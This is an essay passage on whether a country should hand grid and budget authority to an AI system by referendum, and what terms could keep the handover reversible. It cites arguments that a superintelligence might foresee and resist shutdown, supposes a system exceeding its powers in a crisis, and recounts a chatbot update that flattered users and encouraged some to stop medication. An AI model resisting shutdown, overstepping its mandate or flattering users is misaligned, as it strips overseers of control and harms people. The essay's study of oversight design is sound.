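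Paying engineers to check the system's work wouldn't be enough to keep them able to take over from it. People learn to judge difficult decisions by making similar ones themselves, and checking a solution is easier than finding one under pressure. The engineers' reports could sound competent for years after they had lost the ability to take over. They would need to practice making the decisions themselves, but this practice would look more like a waste of money the better the system worked.

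Dependence can also grow outside the control room. Factories might rearrange their shifts around the system's forecasts, and banks might lend on the assumption that it would stay in use. Switching it off could then cause a recession, even if everyone agreed that the country had the right to do so.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why this matters even if the system never does anything wrong. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with you. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating or an unwelcome order, but is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any moment and nobody could stop it. On this view, having once agreed to the arrangement doesn't make you free under it.

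Rost applies this to a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government. It has a mandate for specific tasks, a legal override and regular reauthorisation, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost still finds that the system would dominate the people it served, because a legal override is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. When an ordinary institution dominates people, they can restructure it or replace its officials. Reorganisation would not help here, because the domination comes from the gap in ability between the system and the people.

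Rost compares AI systems with central banks. Legislators can question a central bank's governor and appoint a different one, even if the bank explains its decisions badly. But if an AI system's abilities far exceeded those of its overseers, transparency, questioning and penalties would all fail together, because each depends on people being able to tell whether the system is doing well.

That system is much more capable than a grid controller needs to be. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results, which would allow the grid but not the budget.

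A system might also resist. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that people could rely on shutting down a superintelligence later, since it would see the attempt coming and prepare for it. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company had a rule to "do what the fern wants", the fern couldn't enforce it. Nobody has yet handed a country to such a system, and these arguments may not hold for every design. But voters would be giving up the power to correct a mistake, so the people proposing the handover should have to show that it can be reversed.

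### The case for tying our hands

Some supporters of handover think it should be hard to reverse. Forethought's podcast with Adelstein discussed whether people should be able to take control back or should "tie ourselves to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Constitutions do something similar when they stop a frightened majority from banning newspapers. In the planning country, a government might want the grid back just before an election to keep the lights on in marginal districts.

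Ulysses had good reason to trust his earlier judgement over his later one, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. He was also tied up for only a short stretch of the voyage, and his crew released him afterwards. But a public that wants control of its budget back after ten years may have learned something since the vote. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that when people reasonably disagree, binding the future is less like Ulysses tying himself up than like one side tying up the other. Here, the 40 per cent who voted no would be bound by a decision they opposed.

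Constitutional limits also mostly keep power in the public's hands. Since 1949 Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that would abolish democracy. That rule is permanent, but because its purpose is to stop Germans from voting themselves back into their position of 1934, it is a poor precedent for handing their budget to an AI they can't remove.

Bentham's Bulldog has a better argument, which is that keeping people in charge could also do permanent damage, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On this view, it isn't obvious that leaving power with humans is less risky than giving it to AI, when either choice may later be reversed.

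But people who keep power for another four years can still hand it over afterwards, whereas getting it back after a handover may depend on the system's cooperation. Bentham's Bulldog accepts much of this for the near future, and says that an early handover should ideally include a legal process for humans to retake control, such as a constitutional convention.

Bentham's Bulldog also hopes to give political rights to digital minds, which might become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Taking power back would then mean disenfranchising most of the electorate. If such minds can suffer, they have a claim to protection, and perhaps to votes. But anyone who can copy voters can decide an election, so giving digital minds votes would first require rules about copying. Their possible claim to votes also doesn't support the planning ballot, which gives one system command of the budget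 without giving anyone a vote.

There is a simpler way to address the worry that ministers will take control of the grid before an election. The law can let voters take the powers back and forbid ministers to do so on their own.

### Terms for a limited handover

The planning ballot could include these terms:

> The AI system may give binding orders to balance the power grid and to share out power cuts in a shortage. It may not cut off a hospital, change its own software or control anything else. It may suggest a budget, but only parliament may pass one. Its authority ends after four years. Engineers then take full control of the grid, and the system may only advise them. Six months before that date, voters will answer two questions. Should any AI system have this authority for another four years? If so, should it be the present one? Each yes needs a majority of votes nationwide and in at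 least three of the five regions. If 200,000 voters ask for a referendum on ending the system's authority early, the country must hold one within three months, and a simple majority can end it.

After four years, most of the engineers who ran the grid before the handover will still be working, whereas many would have retired after Jefferson's 19. Because the authority is limited and voters can take it back, a simple majority seems enough, with the regional condition to protect places that might lose electricity first. No threshold would be high enough for a permanent handover, because many of the people it would bind are too young to vote or not yet born.

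The two questions adapt a proposal by Rousseau, who wanted the people to meet regularly and vote on whether to keep their form of government, and then on whether to keep those running it. Separate votes would let voters replace a bad supplier while keeping control by AI, or end control by AI even if they had no complaint about the supplier.

The limits on the system's powers need to be physically enforced. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes fixing an AI system's permitted purposes and prohibited acts in advance, and using interlocks to block high-risk actions before they happen. Hospitals could have switches that aren't connected to the system.

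Rost describes three ways the limits could still fail. Legislators, pleased with the results, may add new powers one at a time, so each addition should require its own referendum. The system may exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it helped. A citizens' assembly could help prevent this by setting limits on emergency action in advance. Some cases will also be unclear, such as whether setting electricity prices is part of balancing the grid. A court advised by its own engineers should decide those.

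When the renewal vote comes, voters will also need evidence of whether engineers can still run the grid without the system. Every year engineers should run the whole grid without it for two weeks, at least one of them in winter, and an independent body should publish how they did. If they do badly, the government has to train them before the system's authority expires. Rome gave its dictators six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, but he was returning power to institutions that could still govern.

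Blackout totals can hide a fault that hurts only a few people. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose letting anyone who deals with an AI system report problems, then checking the reports for patterns that should trigger action. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after releasing it, because users complained online that it flattered them and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues point out that news of a fault like that spreads easily on social media, but news of one that affects a small group may not. If the system kept cutting off the same forty villages, a public reporting service could reveal it before the renewal vote. An outside body should run the service, since the company would have a reason to overlook the villages.

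None of these terms would restrain a system that could keep engineers from taking back the grid. Independent testers should therefore disconnect the system before the vote, without warning it, and see whether engineers can take over. If they can't, the handover should not be on the ballot, because voters would be promised a way to reverse it that doesn't exist.
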